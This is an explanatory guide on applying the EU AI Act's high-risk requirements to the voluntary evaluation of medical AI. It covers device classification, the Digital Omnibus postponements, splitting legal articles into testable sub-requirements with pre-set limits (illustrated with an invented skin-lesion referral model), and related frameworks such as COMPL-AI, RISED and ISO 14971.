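# Using the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements to evaluate and document medical AI without seeking legal conformity

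## What the AI Act requires of high-risk medical AI, and who uses the requirements without being bound by them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the Act's requirements. The third covers limited-risk systems, whose makers mainly have to inform people, for example by telling a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers the many remaining systems, on which the Act places almost no requirements.

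Medical AI that detects disease or guides treatment is usually high-risk under the AI Act. When it is, its maker will have to meet the seven groups of requirements in Articles 9 to 15 before selling it in the EU.

Others use the same seven articles without any legal duty. A university group with a prototype, a hospital that has built its own tool, or a company that will never sell in Europe can use them to plan what to test and what to document. Such a voluntary evaluation neither seeks nor claims legal conformity. It uses the requirements but omits the conformity assessment, the legal procedure that demonstrates that a system fulfils them before it reaches the market.

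### The seven requirements

In outline, and in the Act's own order, the requirements are these:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider must run a continuous process, over the system's whole life, to find foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to reduce them.
- Article 10, data governance: the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
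- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider must write a technical file before the system reaches the market, and keep it current, so that an assessor can check the system against the other requirements.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 13, transparency: the system must come with instructions for use that let the organisation using it interpret its output and use it properly.
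- Article 14, human oversight: the design must allow people to supervise the system while it runs, to disregard its output and to stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it over its life.

None of the seven articles sets a performance threshold. Their requirements depend on the words "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which somebody has to interpret for each system.

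### Provider, deployer and user

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system and then, under its own name, supplies it to others or brings it into use. A deployer, such as a hospital, is the organisation in charge of how the system is used. Medical device law uses different terms, which only partly match these. The main guidance on how the two laws overlap is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers. The AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, both made up of member-state representatives, endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and does not state the Commission's official position.

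A "manufacturer" in device law corresponds to a "provider" in the Act. A "user" in device law is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, a concept the Act does not have. MDCG 2025-6 therefore warns against equating users with deployers. When a doctor employed by a clinic opens a diagnostic program, the doctor is the user and the clinic is the deployer. A hospital that develops a tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The difference between user and deployer matters in an evaluation because Article 13 concerns what the organisation learns about the system, while Article 14 depends heavily on what the person using it can see and do.

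### How a medical system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the two routes to high-risk classification separately. The first, Article 6(1), covers most medical AI and has two conditions, both of which a system must meet. The AI system must be a product under one of the EU product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. These laws include the Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745, the MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (2017/746, the IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. The product must also need third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. According to the draft, the form of delivery does not matter, so a software update,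 an add-on or a remote service can qualify.

The Act thus has no medical risk scale of its own and uses the class that a device already has under the MDR or IVDR. High-risk status under the Act does not raise a device's MDR or IVDR class. MDCG 2025-6 applies the two conditions to each class in a table that is expressly non-exhaustive.

| Device class | Notified body involved? | Conditions of Article 6(1) met? |
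|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, e.g., cosmetic implants) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house devices under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | No | No |

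For AI software under the MDR, the most important distinction is between class I and class IIa, because software in class IIa or higher is high-risk. Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) that Rule 11 of the MDR puts software for diagnostic or therapeutic purposes in class IIa, or in IIb if it may lead to serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, and in III if it may lead to death or irreversible deterioration. They add that almost all commercial AI devices for radiology in Europe are in class IIa or higher. To take an invented example, a model that helps general practitioners decide which skin lesions to refer would be at least class IIa and so high-risk. Medical software with no diagnostic or therapeutic purpose stays in class I, and its manufacturers certify it themselves.

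In-house devices are those that a health institution both makes and uses itself. They are exempt from most of the MDR and IVDR provided no equivalent CE-marked device (one with the EU's mark of conformity) can meet the patients' needs, according to Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR*. No notified body examines them, so they don't meet the second condition of Article 6(1). Because the exemption depends on who makes the device and where it is used, a hospital's own sepsis predictor can be as dangerous as a commercial one and still fall outside Article 6(1).

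The second route, Article 6(2), classifies the uses listed in Annex III of the Act as high-risk, whatever the device class. The compliance company Validaitor points to the entry on emergency call triage and dispatch, which includes the triage of patients in emergency care. An in-house or class I triage tool can therefore be high-risk despite the "no" in its row of the table, which covers only Article 6(1). Article 6(3) lets the provider argue in some cases that an Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment before release.

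The Act still applies to medical AI that is not high-risk. The bans in Article 5 and the disclosure duties in Article 50 apply regardless of device class, as does Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

### The law after the Digital Omnibus

Many accounts of the Act give dates that are now out of date. For example, Agkatsev and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the high-risk rules would take full effect in August 2027. Three months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I, including medical devices. The lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities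 were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the date to depend on when standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

An emergency triage system that is also a class IIa device fits both descriptions. Under the Omnibus, its provider follows the assessment procedure in device law. The Omnibus contains no separate rule on which date applies, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

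The Act still covers medical devices. The final text takes only machinery out of the Act's direct scope, although Parliament had proposed doing this for a whole group of product laws.

The requirements themselves changed little, and Articles 8, 9 and 12 to 15 did not change at all. Under Article 11, small and medium-sized enterprises could already supply the technical documentation in simplified form, on a template that the Commission has to produce. The European Parliament and Council extended this option to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms. They also moved the rule in Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened its scope. The rule had let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, may now do so where strictly necessary and under strict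 safeguards.

The move lets the maker of a class I device, who has no duty under Article 10, cite Article 4a as a legal basis for voluntarily checking whether the device works equally well across ethnic groups. Article 4a already applies, years ahead of Article 10, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare. It creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class. It is less certain that research groups outside the Act's scope can rely on Article 4a, and they would more naturally use the research provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

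Further changes may come before 2028. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited because a product law such as the MDR already gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on fitting the Act's risk and quality management into manufacturers' existing systems. A developer who works through all seven articles today may therefore find that the law later requires somewhat less for a medical device. Tests that address good questions will still have been worth running, but their mapping to legal duties is provisional.

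### Who uses the requirements voluntarily

Research groups have the clearest exemption. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research and development activity more generally, as long as it does not include testing in real-world conditions, as Agkatsev and colleagues note. Running a prototype on stored images is well within these limits, but showing its output to doctors while they decide about actual patients very probably is not. The Omnibus has now extended Article 60, the Act's procedure for real-world testing before market entry, to medical devices, though device law's own rules on such studies still apply. A group that hopes to move to real-world testing one day has reason to organise its evidence with these rules in mind while it is still exempt.

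Hospitals' in-house tools and class I software reach patients without prior review by an outside body. A voluntary evaluation partly fills this gap in scrutiny, although the hospitals and software makers are assessing their own work.

Developers of class IIa and higher devices will come under the requirements in August 2028 and can practise meeting them before then. The case for starting early is strongest where evidence is hard to reconstruct later. A provider can write instructions for use in the final months, but cannot easily find out how annotators labelled the training images years earlier, or what a system did if it kept no log.

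Hospitals can also use the requirements when choosing a product. A hospital that buys diagnostic software in 2027 cannot count on instructions for use that satisfy Article 13, because the article will not yet apply. This may still be true after it applies, since under the amended Article 111(2) a model that was lawfully on the market beforehand stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The hospital can turn the seven articles into questions for the supplier and test some of the answers on its own patients' data. It will rarely see the training data, so it usually cannot check much of what Article 10 requires.

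Groups outside the EU come under the Act only if their system or its output enters the Union. Some follow it anyway because they may later launch in Europe or because their own country has no comparable rules. The Commission encourages this through the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative that invites providers and deployers "from Europe and beyond" to comply with the Act's key obligations.

The Act also provides for voluntary use. Under Article 95, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, and the member states must encourage codes of conduct under which providers or deployers apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. A single provider or an association can draw up such a code. The wording "some or all" helps an evaluator with limited resources justify applying only part of the requirements.

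Article 95, however, concerns only AI systems that are not high-risk, such as ordinary class I software and most in-house tools. A hospital testing a class IIa product before purchase is dealing with a high-risk system, and a laboratory prototype is outside the Act. The hospital and the prototype's developers can use the seven articles without permission, but neither can cite Article 95 as the basis for doing so. Following a code also does not give a system any mark or legal presumption in its favour.

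### Why choose this structure

The best reason to use the requirements voluntarily is their coverage. The MDR and IVDR deal with the risks of medical software but, according to MDCG 2025-6, do not explicitly address those specific to AI. The European Parliament and Council list these risks in the preamble to the Omnibus: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A study that reports only how well a model separates malignant from benign images on one test set covers part of Article 15 and a little of Article 10. It doesn't show whether clinicians notice the model's mistakes, or whether anyone could reconstruct a bad decision six months later. An evaluator who starts from the seven articles has to answer those questions or visibly leave them unanswered. Because the evaluator didn't choose the topics, it is also harder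 to quietly drop one when the results are poor.

Using the requirements voluntarily can also have economic benefits. Providers of high-risk medical AI may keep a single set of technical documentation for both device law and the Act. A research group that organises its evidence under the same headings can therefore hand it to a commercial partner with less rework. Hospitals comparing products can ask each supplier for the same information.

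The requirements are not yet complete enough to use as working instructions. They were written for companies under supervision, and most of the standards that should supply the technical detail are missing. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Two teams could test the same model, set different limits for the "appropriate" level of accuracy that Article 15 requires, and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the article. A reader can judge between them only if each team set its limit before testing and explained why.

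## How a legal requirement is turned into a test

The AI Act leaves providers to define what counts as a sufficient evaluation, at a time when experts still disagree about methods, as El Filali and Bedar point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). Anyone who runs a voluntary evaluation has to do the same work, which breaks down into six steps:

1. Split the provision into sub-requirements, each a single statement that someone can check.
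2. Sort each sub-requirement by what would satisfy it: a measurement, a process that the team can show it follows, or a document.
3. Choose a measure. For a process or a document, write down what an assessor would have to find.
4. Fix an acceptance limit before testing.
5. Collect the evidence, and keep it together with the limit and the reason for the limit.
6. Give a verdict on each sub-requirement.

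Each sub-requirement gets one of four verdicts. It is "met" if the evidence shows that the measure reaches the limit, "not met" if the evidence shows that it falls short, "not shown" if there is too little evidence to decide, and "not testable" if the answer depends on a legal or value judgement.

### An invented example: referring skin lesions

In this invented example, a university hospital has built a prototype that helps general practitioners (GPs) decide which skin lesions to refer to a dermatologist. The GP photographs a lesion, the model flags it for referral or clears it, and the GP then decides whether to refer. The hospital tests the model on 2,000 lesions with known diagnoses. Of these, 200 are melanomas, a skin cancer that can kill if doctors find it late, and 1,800 are benign.

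| | Model flags | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Benign | 360 | 1,440 | 1,800 |
| Total | 544 | 1,456 | 2,000 |

The model misses 16 melanomas and flags 360 harmless lesions. About one in three of the lesions it flags is a melanoma.

### Working through the "appropriate level" of accuracy

Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It also requires the provider to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

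*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly mechanical rule for the first step, splitting. The smallest numbered unit of the legal text is divided again if it contains more than one "shall", "must" or "may". Items in a list take the subject and verb of the sentence that introduces them. The rule makes the split repeatable, but it is too coarse for testing. The opening paragraph of Article 15 has only one "shall" but covers accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and consistency over time. Each of these needs different evidence, so an evaluator has to divide the paragraph further by hand.

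The part on accuracy calls for a measurement (how often the model is right), a process (checking that it stays accurate) and a document (the statement of accuracy in the instructions for use).

The hospital measures sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the model flags (184 of 200, or 92%), and specificity, the share of benign lesions that it clears (1,440 of 1,800, or 80%). The overall share of correct answers would be misleading. The model classifies 1,624 of the 2,000 lesions correctly, or 81%, but a model that cleared every lesion would classify 90% correctly and find no melanomas.

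The next step is to set the limits. Suppose that before the test the hospital chose at least 90% for sensitivity and at least 75% for specificity. In a real evaluation, these numbers should follow from the risk analysis. Paul and Nandy (2026) note in *Governance-as-Code* that nobody can turn "appropriate levels" into a pass or a fail without picking a number. They want teams to declare the number, justify it against the wording of the Act and store it with the result, so that an auditor doesn't have to search a script for it. In their framework, the limits for robustness come from the provider's documented baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art.

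The hospital must also decide in advance how to account for chance. With only 200 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from 87% to 95%. The hospital counts a measure as meeting its limit only if the whole interval meets it.

| Sub-requirement | Kind | What must be true | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds enough melanomas | Measurement | Sensitivity at least 90% | 92% (87% to 95%) | Not shown |
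| The model clears enough benign lesions | Measurement | Specificity at least 75% | 80% (78% to 82%) | Met |
| Accuracy holds over the system's life | Process | A schedule of repeat tests, with results | A schedule, but no results yet | Not shown |
| The instructions for use state accuracy levels and metrics | Document | Both are present | No instructions yet | Not met |
| The two limits are "appropriate" in law | Judgement | No limit possible | None | Not testable |

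The first verdict is justified even though the measured sensitivity of 92% is above the 90% limit, because the test set is too small to rule out a true sensitivity of 88%. At the same detection rate, the hospital would need about 870 melanomas to show that the model reaches the limit. The limit has to be set before the test because the hospital could otherwise lower it to 85% after seeing the result and record "met" without any new evidence.

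The last row gives the limits of what the evaluation can show. The test can measure how many melanomas the model finds, but a regulator or a court could still decide that 90% is too low for this use.

### How much of the Act can be tested

Accuracy is an unusually easy requirement to measure. To find out what the others involve, Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 111 candidate requirements from Articles 8 to 15 and removed 24 that impose no duty of their own on providers or deployers, such as those that only grant permission or concern the Commission's powers. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the remaining 87. "Risk-related" requirements directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data. "Process" requirements call for a procedure or a capability, and "documentation" requirements call for a document.

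| Article | Requirements | Risk-related | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data governance | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
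| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

The raters judged that 31% of the requirements address an AI risk, but a team cannot tell from this which requirements it can test and which it has to document. None of the requirements in Article 12 counts as risk-related, yet a team can test a log by feeding the system known cases and checking what it recorded. Several of the risk-related requirements in Article 10 concern where the data came from and how people labelled them, which an evaluator can often check only from records. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process, but they still lead to many tests, because the process must identify the risks of the particular system and the team then has to find out how serious they are.

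The counts are somewhat uncertain. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for the risk-related group. The raters all came from the same institution and had similar professional backgrounds, so lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently. The study also uses the Act's original text, so its 19 requirements for Article 10 include some from the rule on sensitive data, which the Digital Omnibus has since moved to Article 4a.

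In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) rated all 113 articles of the Act on their technical, normative and organisational relevance to agile teams, which develop software in short cycles. Fewer articles rated high on the technical dimension than on the other two, and the researchers describe technical obligations as "largely indirect, mediated by documentation and process requirements". This only loosely supports the counts by Schnitzer and colleagues, because the study looked for duties that affect a team's daily work. An evaluator will still meet these indirect obligations, because the Act seldom states a property that a model must have. More often it requires a process or a document, and the evaluator has to work out which technical test would show that the process works or that the document is true.

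The same imbalance appears in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), which maps the Act to concrete checks. The paper starts with the seven principles of trustworthy AI from an EU expert group, such as transparency and fairness, and adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It divides these 11 requirements into 48 sub-requirements and assigns 66 verification activities to them. The activities come from international standards, an auditors' manual, the General Data Protection Regulation and similar sources, and from research papers where those sources had gaps.

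Buscemi and colleagues describe each activity by its type and its target. The type is either a control, which checks how an organisation works, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the processes or the final product, and many activities have more than one.

Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms, for example, that an operator can take over from the system, but no activity in the mapping measures whether operators notice its errors. The only activity listed under accuracy is a check of calibration, which is whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Some of the tests only check whether someone else has done testing. In one, the assessor determines whether a team has tested the system's resilience by deliberately causing faults.

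The mapping is most useful for the first two steps of the procedure. It suggests some measures but sets no acceptance limits. Its case study is an AI system that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles. The case study lists both simulated attacks that the team has already run and a fallback mode that the system ought to have, but gives no pass mark for either. The mapping also deliberately leaves out medical-device standards, which a hospital would have to add.

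### COMPL-AI and what followed

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) had already tried to translate the Act's legal requirements into technical ones for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They matched the technical requirements with existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and ran these on 12 prominent models. According to INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that developed COMPL-AI with ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI, the framework uses 27 benchmarks.

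Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all models had trouble with diversity and fairness. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that no model complied fully with the Act. That wording is too strong, because the Act sets no pass mark on any benchmark, and they warn against reading the results as legally binding.

Their account of where legal terms fail to translate into tests has held up better. Some terms have no accepted measure, and others don't specify a required level. "Appropriate traceability and explainability" has both problems, because no suitable tool exists for measuring explainability and "appropriate" does not set a level. They add that legislators leave such terms open on purpose so that judges can use discretion. As a result, parts of the framework have no tests. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) shows no technical requirement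 under human agency in its summary of COMPL-AI, and *VERA* (2026) counts 18 technical requirements, only 12 of which have benchmarks.

Later work addresses different steps of the procedure. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) criticises the measures, arguing that widely used benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics problems, do not measure what the Act requires of general-purpose models, and that many models show signs of having memorised the test questions. *VERA* presents a dashboard for language models and covers how to interpret scores once the requirements are set. Paul and Nandy focus on limits and offer 43 pass-or-fail criteria for generative systems.

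A medical team can use COMPL-AI's method but few of its tests, because those tests are general benchmarks that are not tied to an intended purpose. A medical evaluation has to measure how well a system works for particular patients, users and settings.

### When the tests come first

Some teams instead choose tests on clinical grounds first and attach articles of the Act afterwards. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) did this for language models acting as therapists. They gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients recount a traumatic memory and stay with the distress it causes. The models also completed 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a client challenge an unhelpful thought, and 29 variants with added signs of severe distress.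 Three other language models scored the replies, making more than 5,000 judgements in total.

In the exposure scenarios, the models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, with average scores from 0.91 to 1.00. But when the patient was at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, scores for therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the four models, and two models scored zero for following the treatment protocol. The most common fault was soothing patients by telling them they were safe and directing their attention back to the room, at a stage when the treatment depends on the patient staying with the memory. In the behavioural exercises, added distress reduced one model's score for completing the task from 0.92 to 0.71.

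The evidence for the steepest fall is weak. Only six scenarios involved imminent risk, no clinician checked the scores, and the judges had low agreement on what was therapeutically appropriate (a kappa of 0.27). For the best model in those six scenarios, the paper gives an appropriateness score of 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

Suhas and colleagues propose that developers evaluate such systems along five axes, and they link each axis to the AI Act and to US device rules. The last column below compares their links to the Act with what the experiments covered.

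| Axis | Articles attached | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Following the therapy protocol | 15 | Scored in both therapies |
| False clinical claims | 13, 15 | Only whether replies used valid behavioural techniques |
| Consistency over a long conversation | 15 | Nothing |
| Safety in a crisis | 9, 14 | Single replies, six scenarios at imminent risk |
| Equal performance across demographic groups | 10, 15 | Nothing |

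The article numbers label the axes but don't change what the scores mean or supply data for the two axes that have none. At least one label also fits poorly, because Article 14 is about people supervising a system and no supervisor took part in the experiments. Suhas and colleagues call the mapping "directional, not prescriptive", but they also write that a system that passes all five axes would have the evidence it needs for a conformity assessment under the Act. This is inconsistent with their own table, which has no axis for technical documentation or logging. The labels are mainly useful because listing the articles makes such gaps easy to see.

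Choosing the tests first has a clinical advantage. Nobody would infer from Article 15 that a model might harm a patient by offering comfort at the wrong moment. Only someone who knows the therapy would think to test for that. A good evaluation should therefore use the articles to identify which subjects it must cover and have clinicians decide what to test within them. Before attaching an article to a clinical test, the team should be able to name the sub-requirement that the test addresses and the result that would count as "not met".

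### Compliance by design for medical AI

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) presents a "compliance-by-design" framework that builds legal checks into every phase of a medical system's life. Its eight stages are to classify the system, map the laws that apply, check the data, document performance, define human oversight, assemble the quality and conformity file, monitor real use, and control changes. Each stage has a guiding question and produces a record that an outsider can inspect. A team can reuse documents it already keeps for device law.

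Each record informs later ones. In one constructed example, a chatbot helps patients judge how urgent their symptoms are. Its data record lists the under-representation of consultations with non-native speakers as a known limitation for the performance and monitoring stages, so the people who test the chatbot know to examine that group separately. The framework also covers privacy law and the European Health Data Space, the EU's rules on access to health data. Khan and Saeed point out that a team can obtain and process a dataset lawfully and still fail Article 10 because the data do not represent the patients.

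The framework has no empirical validation so far. Khan and Saeed derived it from legal analysis and illustrated it with constructed cases, and they propose that future studies measure whether independent assessors would produce the same records. The performance stage lists what to report but sets no acceptance limits, so the user must set them, which is the hardest step. Coverage of the Act is also uneven. The table linking the stages to the Act omits Articles 9, 11, 12 and 13. The sixth stage collects risk-management documents and instructions for use, but no stage focuses mainly on logging.

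The hospital with the hypothetical skin-lesion model could skip the conformity part of the sixth stage and still use most of the other stages. Its first record would be a statement of the model's intended purpose, which is to help GPs decide whether to refer a patient, not to help dermatologists make a diagnosis or people check their own skin at home. That statement determines which photographs belong in the test set and whose decisions the hospital needs to study.

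## Risk management: from a list of possible harms to a test plan with limits

Article 9 also starts from the intended purpose. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page divides risk management into four steps, which the provider repeats throughout the system's life: identify the risks, estimate and evaluate them, evaluate any further risks found through monitoring after release, and adopt measures. The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a voluntary evaluation, these steps produce a list of what to test.

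### Article 9 as a working process

The hospital with the hypothetical skin-lesion model has already stated that the model is meant to help GPs decide whether to refer a patient. Next it lists foreseeable misuses. A GP could photograph a lesion under a fingernail, although the training images include none. A busy practice could let a receptionist take the photographs and send home every patient the model clears. Article 9(2) requires an estimate of the risks from both uses, even though the hospital doesn't intend them.

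The hospital then lists hazards, meaning possible sources of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Clinicians will think of most of the clinical hazards. For those specific to AI, Schnitzer and colleagues derived a list of 40 risk sources from the Act's high-risk requirements, including inaccurate data labels, unsuitable hardware and automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. They describe the list as a minimum. It does not explicitly include distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, which could happen here as soon as practices buy new phones. The list gives causes of harm, so the team has to work out how each one could harm a patient. For example, a melanoma labelled as benign could teach the model to classify similar lesions as benign.

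The team estimates a risk by considering how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The likelihood that a patient is harmed by a missed melanoma depends on how often the model clears a melanoma, how often the GP then decides not to refer, and how often the delay changes the outcome. The hospital can measure how often the model errs and study what GPs do, but it needs clinical research to estimate the effect of delay.

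Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that can reasonably be reduced through design, development or technical information. This excludes a shortage of dermatologists, but a voluntary evaluator should still record the shortage because every needless referral lengthens the queue to see one.

The article also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then control what it cannot remove, and inform and, where appropriate, train deployers. For blurred photographs, the hospital could make the software reject them, tell GPs to decide without the model if a second photograph also fails, and explain the problem in the instructions. A warning alone would not be enough if the software could have rejected the image. Article 9(4) also requires the provider to consider how measures can interfere with each other.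 If the hospital lowers the model's cut-off to catch more melanomas, the model will flag more harmless lesions, and GPs who see many false alarms may start to ignore it.

### What Article 9(8) requires of a test

Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The article does not define a probabilistic threshold. The term most naturally means a limit on how often the model may fail, together with how sure the team must be that it stays within that limit. On this reading, "sensitivity of at least 85%" is incomplete until the team adds that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must also be at least 85%.

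*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the paragraph into questions that apply equally well to medicine: which metrics and thresholds the team defined, why they are appropriate, which alternatives it considered, and what risks come with its choice. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated checks against the Act, treats a measurement without an absolute limit as a gap. Neither "better than baseline" nor a limit that covers only the model is enough. The second exclusion matters for the skin-lesion example because the patient depends on the model and the GP together.

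### ISO 14971 and what the Act adds

Device manufacturers will recognise most of this process from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under that standard, they also identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and evaluate the risk that remains, preferring safe design to warnings. They must set criteria for acceptable risk in their risk management plan. Article 9(10) lets providers combine the Act's requirements with such a procedure, so a team that already works to ISO 14971 can extend its hazard file.

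The most important addition is fundamental rights. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a model misses more melanomas in dark skin than in light skin, the extra missed cancers meet this definition, but the inequality itself does not. Article 9 also requires the team to consider the inequality as possible discrimination. Likewise, a leak of patients' photographs is a risk to their privacy even if nobody's health suffers.

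AI-specific risks used to be a large addition too, but the gap has narrowed. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It covers topics including training data, bias, explainability, autonomy, model drift and continuous learning, according to the British edition, BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025) describes annexes in the draft with examples of bias and hazards, which could help a team start its list.

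The supplement excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it covers a lesion classifier but not a symptom chatbot. It also addresses the same types of risk as ISO 14971, according to *Medical devices*, the German standards body DIN's summary of the draft. A team that follows both ISO documents therefore still has to add risks to fundamental rights.

### The hazard table for the skin-lesion model

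The 90% sensitivity limit in the earlier illustration did not come from a risk analysis. The example now starts over with the limits below, which the invented hospital sets before running any test.

| Hazard | Harm | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model clears a melanoma | Late diagnosis, possibly death | Sensitivity on lesions with known diagnoses | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 85% |
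| The model misses more melanomas in one group of patients | Late diagnosis and discrimination | Sensitivity in each named subgroup | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 85% in each |
| The photograph is blurred or badly lit | Late diagnosis | The same lesions, with good and degraded images | Sensitivity falls by at most 5 percentage points, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval |
| The model flags too many harmless lesions | Worry, needless procedures, longer queues | Specificity on lesions with known diagnoses | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 75% |
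| The GP follows a wrong "clear" | A melanoma missed that the GP would have referred unaided | GPs judge cases that include model errors | Fixed before that study starts |

Because the limits apply to the ends of the intervals, they also determine how much data the hospital needs. If the model finds 92% of melanomas in a subgroup, the hospital needs about 100 melanomas from that subgroup to show that sensitivity is at least 85%. With fewer than 22, the model can't meet the limit even if it finds them all. For degraded images, a measured fall of 3 points would not meet the limit if the interval for the fall reached 6.

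Meeting every limit does not make the overall risk acceptable. Suppose true sensitivity is 86% in one subgroup and blurring reduces it by 4 points. With a large enough test set, the model could meet both limits, yet it would miss 18 of every 100 melanomas in blurred photographs of those patients. This is one reason Article 9(5) requires a judgement on the overall remaining risk as well as on each hazard. In a voluntary evaluation, the verdict on the overall judgement is "not testable", but whoever makes that judgement can use the test results as evidence.

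### RISED: numerical gates before a clinical study

The hospital in the example simply chose 85%. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) offers ready-made limits for deciding whether a model is fit to enter a clinical study. It argues that reporting guidelines specify what a study must disclose but not what a model must achieve first. The framework has four gates, each with one main measure. A fifth dimension covers whether the model's scores follow clinical need, but it cannot block a model.

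| Gate | Main measure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that change when the same patient's data are recorded slightly differently | Under 5% |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Decisions that change when the team moves the model's cut-off | At most 10% |
| Deployability | Computing time for a batch of patients | At most 500 milliseconds |

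AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. In RISED, "sensitivity" does not mean the share of melanomas found. For the first three gates, the whole 95% interval has to meet the limit, as in the hospital's own rule. If the interval straddles the limit, the result is inconclusive, which corresponds to "not shown".

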